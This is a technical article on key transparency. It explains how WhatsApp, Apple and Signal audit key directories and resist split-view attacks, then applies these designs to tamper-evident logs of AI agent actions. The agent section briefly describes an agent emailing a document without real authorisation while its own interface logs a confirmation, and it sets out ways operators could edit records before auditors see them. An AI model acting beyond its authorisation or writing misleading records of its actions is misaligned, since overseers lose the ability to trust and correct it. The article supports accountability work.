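Malvai and colleagues designed Parakeet to have a committee of auditors instead of one. With four auditors, of whom at most one is dishonest or broken, each epoch would need three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one honest auditor would have to sign both versions of a split view, and it would refuse. In general, 3*f* + 1 auditors can tolerate *f* bad ones if 2*f* + 1 must sign. WhatsApp began with a single outside signer, so its protection against a split view depends on Cloudflare alone.

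### What the append-only check accepts and rejects

Malvai and colleagues illustrate the check with a tree whose positions have three bits. At epoch 1 the directory has two entries, at positions 000 and 110. Call their hashes *a* and *b*, and suppose they belong to Alice and Bob. Parakeet shortens paths that don't branch, so both entries hang directly from the root:

root₁ = H(*a* ‖ 000 ‖ *b* ‖ 110)

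At epoch 2 the operator adds an entry for John at position 011, with hash *c*. Positions 000 and 011 both start with 0, so the tree gets a new node *m* above them:

*m* = H(*a* ‖ 000 ‖ *c* ‖ 011)  
root₂ = H(*m* ‖ 0 ‖ *b* ‖ 110)

The operator gives the auditor a list of unchanged hashes, *a* and *b*, and a list of additions, *c*. The auditor computes a root from the unchanged hashes alone and compares it with root₁. Then it adds *c*, computes the root again and compares the result with root₂. Both match, so it accepts the epoch.

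Suppose the operator instead replaces Alice's key at position 000, which changes her hash from *a* to *a*′. If the operator lists *a* as unchanged, the auditor can reproduce root₁ but not the new root. If it lists *a*′ as unchanged, the auditor can't reproduce root₁. If it leaves Alice off the unchanged list and presents *a*′ as an addition, the auditor has only *b* to start from and again can't reproduce root₁.

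Removing Bob's entry fails in a similar way. Root₁ can't be computed without *b*, and once *b* is on the list of unchanged hashes, it must also be in the new tree. The operator also can't change the date of an old entry undetected, because the entry's hash covers its epoch number.

Suppose Mallory gets WhatsApp to publish her key as Alice's. The operator adds two entries, Alice|2 with Mallory's key and Alice|1|stale. The VRF places them at, say, 010 and 101. The auditor starts with the unchanged hashes, adds the two new ones and arrives at the new root. It accepts the epoch, as it would have if Alice had bought a new phone. The only difference between the two cases is whose phone holds the matching private key, and the tree doesn't record that.

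The auditor also can't enforce rules about one person's entries. If the operator added Alice|2 but left out Alice|1|stale, the tree would still have grown correctly. Parakeet leaves this to Alice's app, which checks that each of her old keys went stale in the same epoch that the next one appeared.

WhatsApp's directory can't delete entries, so when a user deletes an account, WhatsApp overwrites the stored data behind the account's entries with a fixed value, called a tombstone, and leaves the hashes in the tree. Later audits still work, but nobody can check what those hashes stood for. To limit abuse, apps accept a tombstone only if all the user's older entries have them too, so WhatsApp can't overwrite just one key in the middle of a user's history.

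Malvai and colleagues also wanted to let operators remove old entries from the tree, to save space and comply with privacy law. They found this surprisingly hard to do safely. If Alice hasn't changed her key for years, the operator could delete Alice|10 and Alice|9|stale, give Bob her ninth key, and put both entries back before her app next checked. In their solution, the operator marks entries at one epoch and deletes them at a later one, and Alice's app checks in between. Auditors would confirm that the operator marked only old entries and deleted only marked ones. WhatsApp's white paper describes only the overwriting.

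### What Cloudflare can see

Cloudflare receives positions and hashes, but no phone numbers or readable keys. The VRF hides the phone numbers, as it hides usernames in CONIKS.

The auditor does learn how many entries WhatsApp adds in each epoch, and when. Epochs can be as short as 30 seconds, so these counts show in detail how busy the directory is worldwide. A sudden jump might follow a big software release or a surge of new users in some country, but the proofs wouldn't show which.

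Someone who both reads the proofs and looks people up can learn a little more because, as Malvai and colleagues acknowledge, they can recognise a newly added entry if they have asked about it before. A lookup for Alice reveals the position of her current key and the empty position where its stale marker would go. When an entry appears at that second position, Alice has changed her key. Her new key is somewhere else, so following her further would take another lookup. Cloudflare has no special advantage here, because WhatsApp publishes the proofs for anyone to read.

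### Does the app insist on Cloudflare's signature?

WhatsApp and Cloudflare have not made clear whether the app checks the auditor's signature. In the 2023 white paper, which predates Cloudflare's role, the app checks only WhatsApp's own signature. Galicer and colleagues' slides, from two years later, describe a synchronous auditor as on the path to publication, which suggests that WhatsApp waits for the quick signature before it moves to a new epoch. But the slides don't mention the app checking for that signature. Cloudflare's *Monitor the Auditor* states that the operator "can then distribute these signatures to its end-users", which describes an option rather than a requirement.

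The slides' plan for a corrupted log includes restoring from backups, setting up a new namespace (Cloudflare's term for one audited log) and releasing a new version of WhatsApp. The new version is presumably needed because the app has something about the log built in. That could be Cloudflare's public key, but it could just as well be WhatsApp's own, which is built into the app according to the white paper.

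If only WhatsApp's servers wait for Cloudflare's signature, a dishonest WhatsApp could change its servers and send Bob a root that Cloudflare has never seen. An app that required the signature would reject that root. Without a clear statement from WhatsApp or an independent examination of the app, it's safer to assume that Cloudflare's signature is a public record that the app doesn't enforce.

### Delays and outages

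Even an app that required the quick signature could accept an epoch that later failed validation. WhatsApp could change Alice's entry in place, get a signature on the new root, and show Bob the false key before Cloudflare recomputed the tree. The attack would leave lasting evidence because no valid proof could connect the two roots. But Bob's messages might already have been read by then.

The length of that window is not public. Meunier and Galicer explain that they separated the two steps so that validation wouldn't have to be quick, and Cloudflare's documentation describes it only as asynchronous. The computation itself needn't take long. In Parakeet's tests, a cheap rented server verified a batch of 1,024 updates in 69 milliseconds. At 120 updates a second, a 30-second epoch would have 3,600 updates, and verifying them would take about a quarter of a second if the time grew in proportion.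 A directory as large as WhatsApp's takes more work per update, and the auditor also has to download the proof. Cloudflare found that its standard service for running small programs could validate only small epochs, so it moved the job to a container with more computing power.

Galicer and colleagues report that the system has had outages. In one type, epochs stopped advancing until the two companies fixed the problem and Cloudflare resumed signing. Meanwhile, a backlog of new keys built up. When publishing restarted, the proofs were up to six times their usual size, which was more than Cloudflare had planned for, and validation fell further behind. Shorter epochs keep the proofs small, but they require both companies' systems to be available almost all the time.

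Cloudflare's timestamps caused another difficulty, because each signature includes the time and Cloudflare can't easily reproduce an old one if WhatsApp needs it again after a fault. The slides describe these incidents as operational trouble. They report no corruption of either company's records and mention no attempt by WhatsApp to tamper with the directory. This is the companies' own account of their system, though others can check part of it using the public proofs.

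If the log were corrupted or lost, WhatsApp could ask Cloudflare's system to disable the namespace, which makes it read-only, and start a new one. The append-only guarantee wouldn't carry over to the new log unless somebody compared the two separately.

### How anyone else can repeat the check

Cloudflare publishes a command-line tool called Plexi, which anyone can install with Rust's standard package manager. The command `plexi ls` lists the logs that an auditor covers. In Cloudflare's published example, it lists only whatsapp.key-transparency.v1. Given that name and the auditor's address, `plexi audit` checks Cloudflare's signature on the epoch and can also verify the append-only proof on the user's own computer. For epoch 489,193, it reports success on both checks.

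A researcher could also check WhatsApp's proofs without relying on Cloudflare. The proofs are in public storage and the Auditable Key Directory's code includes a verifier, so the researcher could download every proof and recompute each step. This would show whether Cloudflare had approved an epoch that it should have rejected.

Few people seem to have taken up auditing. Galicer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of expertise, the number of incompatible designs, and the difficulty of auditing at WhatsApp's scale on ordinary hardware. Checking one epoch is easy, but an auditor has to run a service to keep up with 2,880 a day.

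A volunteer also needs to know that the audited tree is the one their own phone is using. According to the white paper, the root in a public proof should match the root that the app computes. But the app it describes shows Bob only whether verification succeeded, is pending or failed. Unless he can extract the root from his phone, he can confirm that WhatsApp's public directory grew correctly but not that his app got its keys from that directory.

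## How do Apple and Signal detect a provider that shows different logs to different users?

Apple and Signal both guard against a split view, in which a dishonest operator shows Alice one version of the key directory and Bob another. Apple has iPhones exchange hashes of its log inside a small share of encrypted messages, so two phones that received different logs can discover the difference. Signal's app rejects a log unless three auditors, two of them outside companies, have signed it within the past week.

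### Two roots for one epoch

Suppose the directory has been honest up to epoch 499, and Alice's only key is her real one. For epoch 500 the operator builds two trees. Nothing changes for Alice in the first, but the second lists Mallory's key as her newest. The operator signs both roots:

Alice receives Sign(500 ‖ root_A)  
Bob receives Sign(500 ‖ root_B)

Alice's app looks up her entry under root_A, finds only her real key and shows no warning. Bob's app looks up Alice under root_B, gets a valid inclusion proof for Mallory's key and accepts the key. Both trees keep everything from epoch 499, so their append-only proofs also pass.

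*Think Global, Act Local* (2020), a paper on comparing roots between users, formally defines a split-view attack as successful if the operator gets people to accept roots that commit to logs with different contents. A protocol resists the attack if an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of succeeding. The paper includes a proof that its protocol for comparing roots meets this standard.

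Bob's app rejects any later root that doesn't extend the last one it accepted, so the operator has to maintain a separate log for him for as long as he uses that phone. His app could expose the operator at any point during that time, but only if it receives some information from the other branch.

### Three defences

The IETF's architecture draft, which McMillion last revised in November 2026, gives three ways for that information to reach Bob. McMillion warns that an app with none of them is insecure.

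An operator can have a trusted third party, such as an auditor, follow the log and sign its root. The operator attaches this signature to its answers, so users never contact the auditor, although their apps need its public key. This defence assumes that the auditor doesn't collude with the operator.

Bob's app can also query the log anonymously. It gets a root in the usual way, then requests the same information over a channel that hides who is asking. If the operator gave Bob a false root but answers the anonymous request with the root that everyone else has, Bob's app finds the mismatch. If it instead answers anonymous requests with the false root, any other user who runs the same test finds a mismatch. The operator might correctly guess who is asking once or twice, but not indefinitely.

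The anonymous test works only if the operator can't recognise Bob, so his request must not contain a cookie, a login token or the size of the log when he last saw it. It also must not come immediately before or after one of his normal requests, because the timing could identify him.

The remaining defence is for users to compare roots with each other, which engineers call gossip. Two users can do this by scanning a QR code in person. Gossip depends on a chain of comparisons linking any two users. If some groups aren't linked, the operator can show each of them a different log.

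Alice and Bob rarely look at the log at the same moment, so their roots may differ simply because an honest log has grown in between. The companion draft, *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), solves this with reference versions of the log, chosen at regular intervals by a fixed rule. Each app computes the roots of the latest few reference versions, preferably at least two, and the two apps' lists must have at least one root in common. If Alice has the roots for reference versions 7 and 8, and Bob has those for 8 and 9, their roots for version 8 should match, but they will differ if the operator split the log after version 7.

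Alice and Bob can detect a split view by exchanging their two roots, which total only 64 bytes. But to prove to outsiders that the operator caused it, they need to exchange the operator's signed responses, which the operator can't disown.

### Apple's signed promises

Apple announced Contact Key Verification for iMessage, its messaging service, in December 2022 and released it a year later. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* explains that the system adds a transparency service alongside the existing key directory. When Alice writes to Bob, her phone gets his keys from the directory and checks them against the transparency service's log. If the check fails and both have turned the feature on, a warning appears in their conversation.

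Each of Alice's devices also periodically requests her entry from the directory, checks it against the log, and compares the log's data with a list that her devices keep in encrypted storage. Apple can't read or change that list. The comparison covers whether Alice has turned the feature on, because an attacker who could mark her as not using it would prevent Bob's phone from warning him.

Apple's service usually adds changes to the log within minutes. Until then, like CONIKS, it provides a signed promise to add the new key. Apple calls this promise a signed mutation timestamp. The service has 48 hours to add the key, and other phones check that it did.

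An attacker who controlled both of Apple's services could exploit this delay. Bob's phone might accept Mallory's key based on a signed promise to log it, then take up to two days to detect that the key was never logged. The promise would then be evidence against the service, but Mallory would already have read Bob's messages. The IETF's design avoids this particular delay by adding new keys to the log immediately instead of promising to add them later.

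The iMessage app also verifies append-only proofs for the most important logs on the phone, whereas WhatsApp leaves this to auditors. An attacker therefore can't remove an entry from the log that Bob's phone has been following. These proofs don't prevent a split view, so Apple added gossip.

### How many messages would expose a split view?

A small percentage of iMessages carry hashes of the log in their encrypted part. The receiving phone checks whether these hashes are consistent with the log Apple has shown it. Users don't have to do anything, and the check also covers people who would never scan each other's QR codes.

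Apple hasn't published the percentage, so take 1% as an illustration. Suppose Bob is on the false log and exchanges messages with people on the honest one. Each message has a 99% chance of carrying no hash. If the messages are independent, the chance that *n* of them all fail to expose the attack is:

0.99^*n*

After 300 messages, the chance of no detection is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Someone who exchanges 30 messages a day would reach 300 in ten days. If only one message in a thousand carried a hash, the chance of no detection would be 74% after 300 messages and would fall to 5% only after about 3,000.

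Only messages between people who see different logs count. If the operator targets Bob alone, nearly all his messages count. If it targets a group of 20 people who mostly write to each other, their internal messages reveal nothing, because everyone in the group sees the same false log. If each member also exchanges three messages a day with outsiders, the group exchanges 60 a day and reaches 300 in five days. If the whole group exchanges only one message a week with outsiders, reaching 300 takes nearly six years. A group that exchanges no messages with outsiders gets no warning.

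Most iMessage users probably have a contact outside any group an attacker would choose. An AI developer's counterparties are less likely to have one, because a hosting company and a shop that dealt with the same developer's agents may have no reason to contact each other.

### Gossip through a channel that the attacker controls

The estimate also assumes that the hashes arrive unaltered. Encryption protects them, but the attack gives people the wrong encryption keys. If Mallory sits between Alice and Bob, she can decrypt a message, replace the hash with one that the recipient expects, and encrypt it again. Bob may therefore have to learn of the attack from a conversation that Mallory hasn't intercepted.

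An operator could try to intercept all of Bob's conversations by putting false keys for his contacts in the log it shows Bob, and a false key for Bob in the log it shows everyone else. Bob's owner check would miss the false key because it would cover only the log shown to him. The operator would need to control every conversation Bob had with people who see the other log, and missing one could expose the deception.

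Comparing codes by hand would help here. Apple's version compares account keys, which sign the keys of each person's devices, so one comparison also covers phones they buy later. If Bob and Emily have verified each other, a change to either account key triggers an error. Mallory can't silently take over their conversation, so they can still use it to exchange hashes.

In *Fortress*, Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) examine this circularity in general. If users send roots through the operator's own servers, they need a way to tell whether the operator has changed the roots. Digital signatures would work if everyone had everyone else's correct signing keys, but distributing correct keys is the problem that key transparency was meant to solve. Even if users start with the correct keys, some will lose their phones and need new keys. The operator can then substitute a false key and cut such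 a user off from everyone else. Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that users need some contact outside the service.

Fortress is designed to require as little contact between users as possible. Relying on one friend to vouch for a user's new key is risky, because an operator that has compromised the friend can approve a false key, then use that key to approve more. In Fortress, a contact accepts the new key only after a majority of the user's other contacts confirm that they see the same one. Many contacts don't know each other, so it also uses contacts of contacts. If the operator is honest, a user who loses everything needs to meet only one direct contact, for example to scan a code on a flatmate's phone.

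Fortress guarantees that in each epoch either everyone accepts the same data or at least one honest user gets public proof of misconduct. This holds only if the operator hasn't compromised users who are too close together in the network. The proof also assumes that all users are online in every epoch, which is false for phones. Kucherenko and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol isn't ready for deployment. They also criticise an earlier system by Yadav and colleagues because detection depends on when people who are shown different logs happen to communicate. Apple's gossip has the same limitation, since the attack lasts until a message with a hash gets through.

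### Apple's missing public auditor

Apple acknowledged that gossip and checks on the phone would miss some problems that only third-party auditors could detect. It still launched with an internal auditing service, citing the size of the log. The log received more than two billion entries a week, while the largest certificate logs had received about two billion in four years. Apple wanted to fix bugs at that scale first, and said it planned to share more about its public auditing strategy in 2024.

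In September 2026 Apple's page still gave 2024 as the date for those details. A web search found no later plan and no named outside auditor, although it could have missed either. An internal auditor can catch software errors and perhaps an intruder who has broken into the log but not the auditor. It offers little protection if Apple is dishonest or a government forces the company to cooperate.

Apple also writes the software that performs the checks. McMillion warns that an operator able to send one user a modified app can defeat key transparency for that user, for instance by turning off verification. One remedy is to record every released version of the app in a public append-only log and have devices refuse any version that isn't in the log. The operator then can't give Bob a special version without making it visible to everyone. If the source code is also public, outsiders can inspect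 what each version does.

### Signal's three auditors

Signal launched Automatic Key Verification in August 2026 with two outside auditors, which Yen names as Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits reports that the app requires signatures from three auditors, these two and Signal's own.

Each auditor follows the log and commits to signing only one continuous history. Signal's own auditor adds no independent check on a dishonest Signal, but it could help if an intruder took over the directory but not the auditor. The two outside auditors give stronger protection, because to show Alice and Bob different histories indefinitely, Signal would have to get both of them to sign both histories or steal their signing keys.

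Trail of Bits wrote its auditor from scratch using the specification. Slides for an IETF meeting list this auditor as written in Rust and Signal's as written in Java, and a meeting summary from the IETF (2025) describes Cloudflare's as written in TypeScript. Separate programs are less likely to share a bug that makes all three accept a corrupted log, although an error in the specification could still affect them all.

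The app periodically checks its user's own phone number and username in the log. It checks a contact only if it has the contact's phone number and the user taps "Verify automatically" on the safety number screen. Bob should repeat the check now and then, because Mallory could add a false key for Alice and later restore the real one. His app can't tell an attack from an ordinary key change, so he would still need to ask Alice about the change some other way.

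Lookups in Signal's log aren't tied to an account, which makes it harder for the operator to single Bob out. This falls short of the anonymous test in the IETF draft because the operator may be able to guess who sent a request for Bob's own number, and because Yen doesn't describe the app comparing roots over a second channel.

### The week before Signal's app raises a warning

Signal's app accepts a root that the auditors haven't signed yet if that root extends a history that all three signed within the last seven days. This lets the auditors fall behind for a while without interrupting the service, but a dishonest operator can exploit the same allowance.

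Suppose all three auditors sign a root at noon on 1 March. The operator then creates two branches from that point. It shows the honest one to Alice and the auditors, and shows Bob the other, which contains Mallory's key. Bob's app verifies that his branch extends the version the auditors signed and that their signatures are recent enough.

The auditors keep signing the honest branch, but the operator can't use those new signatures for Bob's branch because its contents are now different. After noon on 8 March, the operator has no signature recent enough to show Bob, and his app warns him. Trail of Bits confirms that a fully malicious server could maintain a split view for at most a week before warnings appear.

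That is a long time for an attacker to read messages, but the app enforces it as a limit. WhatsApp's auditor signs a new root within seconds, but it's unclear whether WhatsApp's app requires the signature.

The warning is vague. According to Trail of Bits, the app displays a message that automatic key verification is "currently unavailable for your device", which can also appear for harmless reasons. Bob would need to realise that he should compare safety numbers with Alice. Neither Yen nor Trail of Bits describes a way for Bob's app to publish the signed root from the false branch, which others could use to prove that the operator had split the log.

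The operator might also try to erase the evidence. If Bob reinstalls the app or loses his phone, his new app may have no record of the false branch, and the operator can quietly return him to the honest one. McMillion therefore recommends that the permitted auditor delay be much shorter than the typical time between such losses. A week is probably short enough for accidental losses, since most people keep a phone for years, but it offers less protection if the operator can force Bob to register again. For that case, McMillion recommends having a third party run the log, and also suggests that apps could refuse keys that are too new. With a seven-day limit, refusing new keys could mean waiting a week to write to someone with a new phone.

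### How many auditors have to sign?

The IETF draft also allows several auditors to act as one and produce a joint signature. McMillion requires a majority of them to take part. If any two of four auditors could sign instead, one pair could sign the log shown to Alice while the other pair signed a different log shown to Bob, without any auditor signing both.

As with Parakeet's committee, the protection comes from overlap. With *n* auditors and *t* required signatures, two groups large enough to sign share at least 2*t* − *n* members, all of whom would have to sign conflicting histories. Requiring more signatures therefore makes collusion harder, but it also lets fewer absent auditors halt the system:

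| Auditors | Signatures required | Dishonest auditors needed for a split view | Absent auditors that halt signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring a bare majority guards against honest auditors accidentally approving different logs, but if two of three signatures are enough, a single dishonest auditor can make a split view possible. Signal's rule, in the last row, gives the most protection against collusion, but if any one auditor stops signing, automatic verification fails for everyone within a week. The seven-day allowance makes this strict rule more practical because it gives an auditor time to recover from an outage.

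Users who don't trust the auditors could still compare roots themselves. McMillion suggests offering this as a higher-security setting, in which an app behaves as though no third party existed. The app would regularly compare roots over an outside channel and recheck any recently added key it had used, in case the operator removed the key before its owner saw it.

### What limits the time to detection?

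An operator that wants to use a false key for Alice can try to hide it from her in several ways, and a different setting limits each:

| What the operator does | What exposes it | What limits the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the key to the log that everyone sees | Alice's owner check | How often her app runs the check |
| Adds the key only to Bob's branch | An outdated auditor signature, or a comparison of roots | The permitted auditor delay, or how often users compare roots |
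| Keeps Alice on an old version of the log | The age of the version | The oldest version her app accepts |

McMillion and Linker leave these values to each operator. Alice's app needs an accurate clock, because it compares its own time with the time recorded in the log's newest entry. It also subtracts the time of the last version the auditor signed from the time of the newest entry, and rejects the answer if the difference exceeds the limit.

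The time between checks and the permitted age of the log can add up. Suppose Alice's app checks her entry once a week and accepts a version of the log up to a day old. The operator adds Mallory's key on Monday at noon, a little less than a day before Alice's Tuesday check, and answers that check with a version from just before the key appeared. Her app finds the key the following Tuesday, almost eight days after it was added. Detection may take longer if her phone is often off and so checks less often than the operator planned.

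The public figure for Signal is its seven-day limit on signatures. Yen describes the owner checks as periodic but doesn't give an interval. Apple's 48-hour period applies only to promised entries, and Apple hasn't published enough about its gossip for outsiders to work out how long a split view would last.

All these limits depend on Alice eventually coming back online. Under the IETF design, an operator may let old entries expire to save space. If Alice is away for longer than an entry's lifetime, the operator could add a false key, replace it and let the evidence expire before she returns. An abandoned account may have no one checking it.

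The operator can also refuse to answer. Alice's app can't distinguish a refusal meant to hide an attack from a broken server, so McMillion recommends that the app treat a persistent failure to answer as possible misconduct and tell the user so. By that standard, Signal's "currently unavailable" message is too mild when the failure persists.

### Formal proofs of the IETF protocol

The IETF's drafts are nearly complete but are not yet standards. The architecture draft is on the agenda of the IETF's steering group for 3 December 2026, and the protocol draft is still with its working group. Nobody appears to have formally verified the whole protocol by proving mathematically that its rules provide the promised security.

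Linker (2025), in *Key Transparency Verification Update*, told the working group in July 2025 that the proofs were harder than expected. Work on them had already revealed some small issues in the draft, which the group addressed. In November, Linker (2025) still had nothing definite to announce. In March 2026, Linker (2026) reported a first result, a proof for a simplified search for a user's newest key. The proof covers only users who query the same epoch, and extending it to different epochs requires further proofs about how users monitor the log and move through its versions.

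That extension matters for split views because Alice and Bob normally use the directory at different times and depend on later checks to connect what they saw. A separate paper, Brandt, Filić and Markelon's *A Formal Treatment of Key Transparency Systems with Scalability Improvements*, found that key transparency still lacked a comprehensive formal security model despite its adoption by industry, and proposed one. Signal based its system on an earlier IETF draft and made its own changes, so a complete proof of the current protocol wouldn't automatically apply to Signal's system.

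## What would a developer's agent log look like if it were built like a key directory?

A developer could build an agent log from nearly the same parts as a key directory. Each action would get an entry in a hash tree, and the developer would publish a signed root every few minutes for an outside auditor to check. Researchers and engineers proposed several similar systems in 2026, but these are drafts and prototypes. OpenAI and Anthropic already give business customers records of agent activity, though their documentation mentions no published root or outside auditor. Apple and WhatsApp have the most similar AI systems with public logs, but those logs record which software runs on AI servers, not what any agent did.

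### What one entry holds

Take the hosting company again. Suppose Emily asks an agent to clear out some old backups, and it deletes the wrong folder on the company's server. The developer's entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | agent-7, with the versions of its model and software |
| Sequence number | 5,212 |
| Time | 4 May, 14:03:20 UTC |
| Tool | Remote command line |
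| Input | Delete the folder /customers on host.example |
| Output | 48,210 files deleted |
| Authorising user | Emily, with the permission she gave |

Most of these fields appear in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF project for registering signed statements, such as those about software, in a log that outsiders can verify. The draft's log entries also record whether each tool changed data or only read it, and can include a hash of the agent's reasoning.

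A key directory records essentially one kind of event, a change of keys, but a developer has to decide which of an agent's actions to log. Emirdag requires an entry for every "material" action, which covers payments, contracts, access to regulated data, decisions about people's rights, and changes to outside systems that are hard to undo. The deletion clearly qualifies. If the agent had only read the folder, the developer would have to judge whether it held regulated data.

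The log also needs entries for attempted actions. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, calls for a record even when a safeguard blocks the action. It also distinguishes sending a command from observing its effect. The distinction would matter to the hosting company, because an agent can send a delete command and lose the connection before learning whether it worked.

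The authorising user is the hardest field to fill in reliably. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm's agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log records a user's confirmation, but the agent's own chat interface wrote that entry. The firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no permission covering the email. Zhao argues that a useful approval must come from an authorisation server and specify the details that matter, here the recipient and the hash of the attachment.

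According to Zhao, an IETF working group's current draft on agent identity requires tamper-evident audit records, but its seven minimum fields leave out details such as the recipient. An entry could meet that minimum by recording that agent-7 ran a delete command, without showing whose files it deleted.

### Committing to confidential details

The developer can't publish entries in full, because they may contain passwords, business plans or medical records. As in CONIKS, it could put commitments in the tree and keep the contents on its own servers. A separate commitment for each field would let it reveal some fields and withhold others:

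field commitment = H(field ‖ random value)  
entry = H(position ‖ all the field commitments)

To show the hosting company what happened, the developer reveals the time, tool, input and output, with the random value for each, but sends only the commitment for Emily's name. The company can recompute the entry's hash and check it against the root without learning who Emily is.

The random values matter here because many fields are easy to guess. Under Emirdag's draft, a developer who removes a sensitive value from a record leaves a plain SHA-256 hash in its place. If the value were a payment amount, anyone who can read the record could hash every plausible amount until one matched. *Mandato* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions against signed mandates, also keeps hash commitments to sensitive values so that the operator can disclose them later without retaining personal data in bulk.

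A commitment can't restore lost contents. If the developer deletes the input of action 5,212, the hash remains in the tree but nobody can work out what the agent was told to do. An agent log therefore needs a rule for how long the developer must keep the contents, as well as a rule against changing the tree.

### What replaces the username?

An action has no single obvious name, and the choice of label determines who can find it.

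The simplest option is to file each action under the agent's own identifier. Following SEEMless, the developer could store the deletion under agent-7|5212 and hide its position with a VRF. Emirdag also groups records by agent, using an identifier that stays the same across restarts and model updates. Grouping by agent suits the developer's investigators, but the hosting company has no way to know that agent-7 exists.

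The label in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) is the hash of the authorisation token that an agent presents when it calls a service. The agent's owner and anyone else who holds the token can compute the label. The token needs at least 128 bits of randomness so that nobody can guess it. The hosting company could use this label only if the agent had presented a token to its server, which an agent that got in with a stolen password might never have done.

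A third option is to label entries by counterparty. The hosting company could then ask for host.example|1, host.example|2 and so on, and the developer could prove which of them were absent. But a company may have dozens of domain names, IP addresses and cloud accounts, and a lookup finds only exact matches. If the developer had filed the deletion under the server's IP address, a search for host.example would miss it, and the proof of absence would still be valid.

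The developer could file each entry under all three labels. This would triple the number of positions in the tree but add only about two hashes to each inclusion proof. The developer and its auditor would do most of the extra work, because they process every position.

### Who may ask?

A key directory exists to hand out keys, so Bob needs little more than Alice's number to look up her key. An agent log needs rules about who can read it. Emily could see the actions she authorised, and the hosting company could see entries under its domain after proving that it controls it. An investigator might have wider access. Emirdag requires access to be limited by permission and purpose, and lists auditors, regulators, insurers and counterparties as possible readers.

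Access rules interfere with one defence against a split view. In the IETF's key transparency design, Bob can repeat a request anonymously, so the operator can't tell whom it needs to deceive. The hosting company can't repeat its request anonymously if it must identify itself before seeing an entry. It can still download the root anonymously and compare it with the root it received with its answer, because nobody can learn the log's contents from a root.

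Figuera avoids access rules by encrypting the entries in a public log so that only the agent's owner can read them. Some information still leaks, because anyone can see which service signed an entry, and a shared code links entries made with the same token. An observer could therefore count how often an agent used a particular bank without reading any transaction.

### A stream of events

A key directory has one current value for Alice, but an agent log has no current value because each new action is added to the log without replacing the one before it.

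The add-only tree that WhatsApp uses can handle this, since it already gives each new key its own entry. An agent log wouldn't need the stale markers. But the VRF scatters new entries across the tree, so the auditor has to process every new entry to confirm that nothing else changed.

A tree that stores entries in order of arrival is much easier to audit, because a few dozen hashes can cover an epoch of any size, but nobody can look up a name without searching the whole log. Google's design, which builds a map from a log, would suit agents better. The map would index the entries for every agent, user and counterparty. Someone would still have to rebuild the map to check that it omits nothing, but they could do this once a day while another auditor checked the log every few minutes.

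Emirdag instead gives each agent its own hash chain:

chain hash = H(content hash ‖ previous chain hash ‖ time ‖ agent identifier)

Each record depends on the one before it, so the operator can't change the order of an agent's actions without breaking the chain. Agents with different identifiers don't wait for each other. However, connecting an agent's first record to its millionth takes nearly a million steps, whereas a tree would need about 20 hashes. No single root covers all of a developer's agents either, so an outsider would have to track every chain separately.

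### Ten million actions a day

Suppose a developer's agents take 10 million actions a day, and the developer publishes a new root every ten minutes. That gives 144 epochs a day with about 69,000 actions each. After a year the tree holds 3.65 billion entries, so an inclusion proof needs about log₂(3.65 billion) ≈ 32 hashes, or roughly 1 kilobyte at 32 bytes per hash.

Malvai and colleagues also estimated ten million new and replaced keys a day at WhatsApp, so a log of this size would not be unprecedented. At the speed they measured on a cheap server, an auditor would need about five seconds to check each ten-minute epoch, or somewhat longer for a very large tree.

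At a billion actions a day, the inclusion proof after a year would grow only to about 39 hashes, but checking the add-only tree would occupy the same server for nearly eight minutes out of every ten. Storing entries in order of arrival seems necessary at that volume.

The contents take up far more room than the hashes. If the inputs and outputs of an action average 10 kilobytes, 10 million actions produce 100 gigabytes a day, or 36.5 terabytes a year. The auditor doesn't need the contents, but the developer needs them to open an old entry.

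At the end of each epoch, the auditor would sign much the same data as Cloudflare does for WhatsApp:

Sign(log name ‖ epoch number ‖ root ‖ time)

As with WhatsApp's key directory, neither this signature nor the later append-only check would show that an entry is true. The auditor couldn't tell whether agent-7 deleted 48,210 files or whether Emily approved the deletion.

In the example, the agent deletes the folder at 14:03 and the developer publishes the root at 14:10. Until then, the developer can rewrite the entry without leaving a trace. If the hosting company asks on 16 May, the developer can send it the opened fields, about 32 hashes and the signed root from 4 May. The company can then recompute the root to check that the entry has not changed since 14:10 on 4 May.

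Shorter epochs would give the operator less time to rewrite records. Emirdag's draft has no epochs and instead requires the operator to submit each record within 300 seconds of capturing it. But the operator supplies the capture time, and the draft sets no maximum delay between an action and its capture, so an operator could edit a record for a day and then claim to have just captured it. The record would show the day's delay unless the operator also falsified the time of the action.

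### How much should the auditor see?

If an agent log revealed as little to its auditor as WhatsApp's directory does, the auditor couldn't see which agents were active, but also couldn't check anything about an individual agent. If the developer skipped from agent-7|5211 to agent-7|5213, the tree would still grow correctly and the auditor wouldn't notice the missing entry.

In Emirdag's design, the outside party can read the agent identifier, time and sequence number of every record without opening the rest of it. It rejects any record whose number isn't exactly one higher than the last. But these fields also show it when each agent works and how busy it is, which the developer and its customers may consider a trade secret.

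This outside party, which Emirdag calls an evidence custodian, also stores the signed records and runs the log. Emirdag considers the guarantees "void" if the operator does both jobs. That is stricter than key transparency, where WhatsApp runs its own directory and Cloudflare checks it. An auditor that has kept the old roots can catch an operator rewriting its log, so some guarantees still hold when the operator controls the log. The advantage of a custodian is that it can still produce its copy of a record after the developer has lost or deleted the original. But if the custodian and the operator collude, they can rewrite the evidence.

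### Actions that nobody can reverse

When Alice discovers Mallory's key in the directory, she can have it removed. Mallory keeps the messages she has already read but can't read new ones. Detection is useful here because the attack would otherwise continue. But an agent can do all its damage in one action, and publishing a root seven minutes later won't restore the hosting company's files.

A developer could make the agent wait for a signed receipt before taking an irreversible action. Waiting for the next root would take up to ten minutes, but a custodian that admits records one at a time could issue a receipt much sooner. The entry made before the action could record only what the agent was about to do, so a second entry would have to record the result. Waiting for a receipt wouldn't save the files unless a person or program examined the command and could stop it. *Mandato* puts such a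 check before the action and logs each decision.

### Other proposals for agent records

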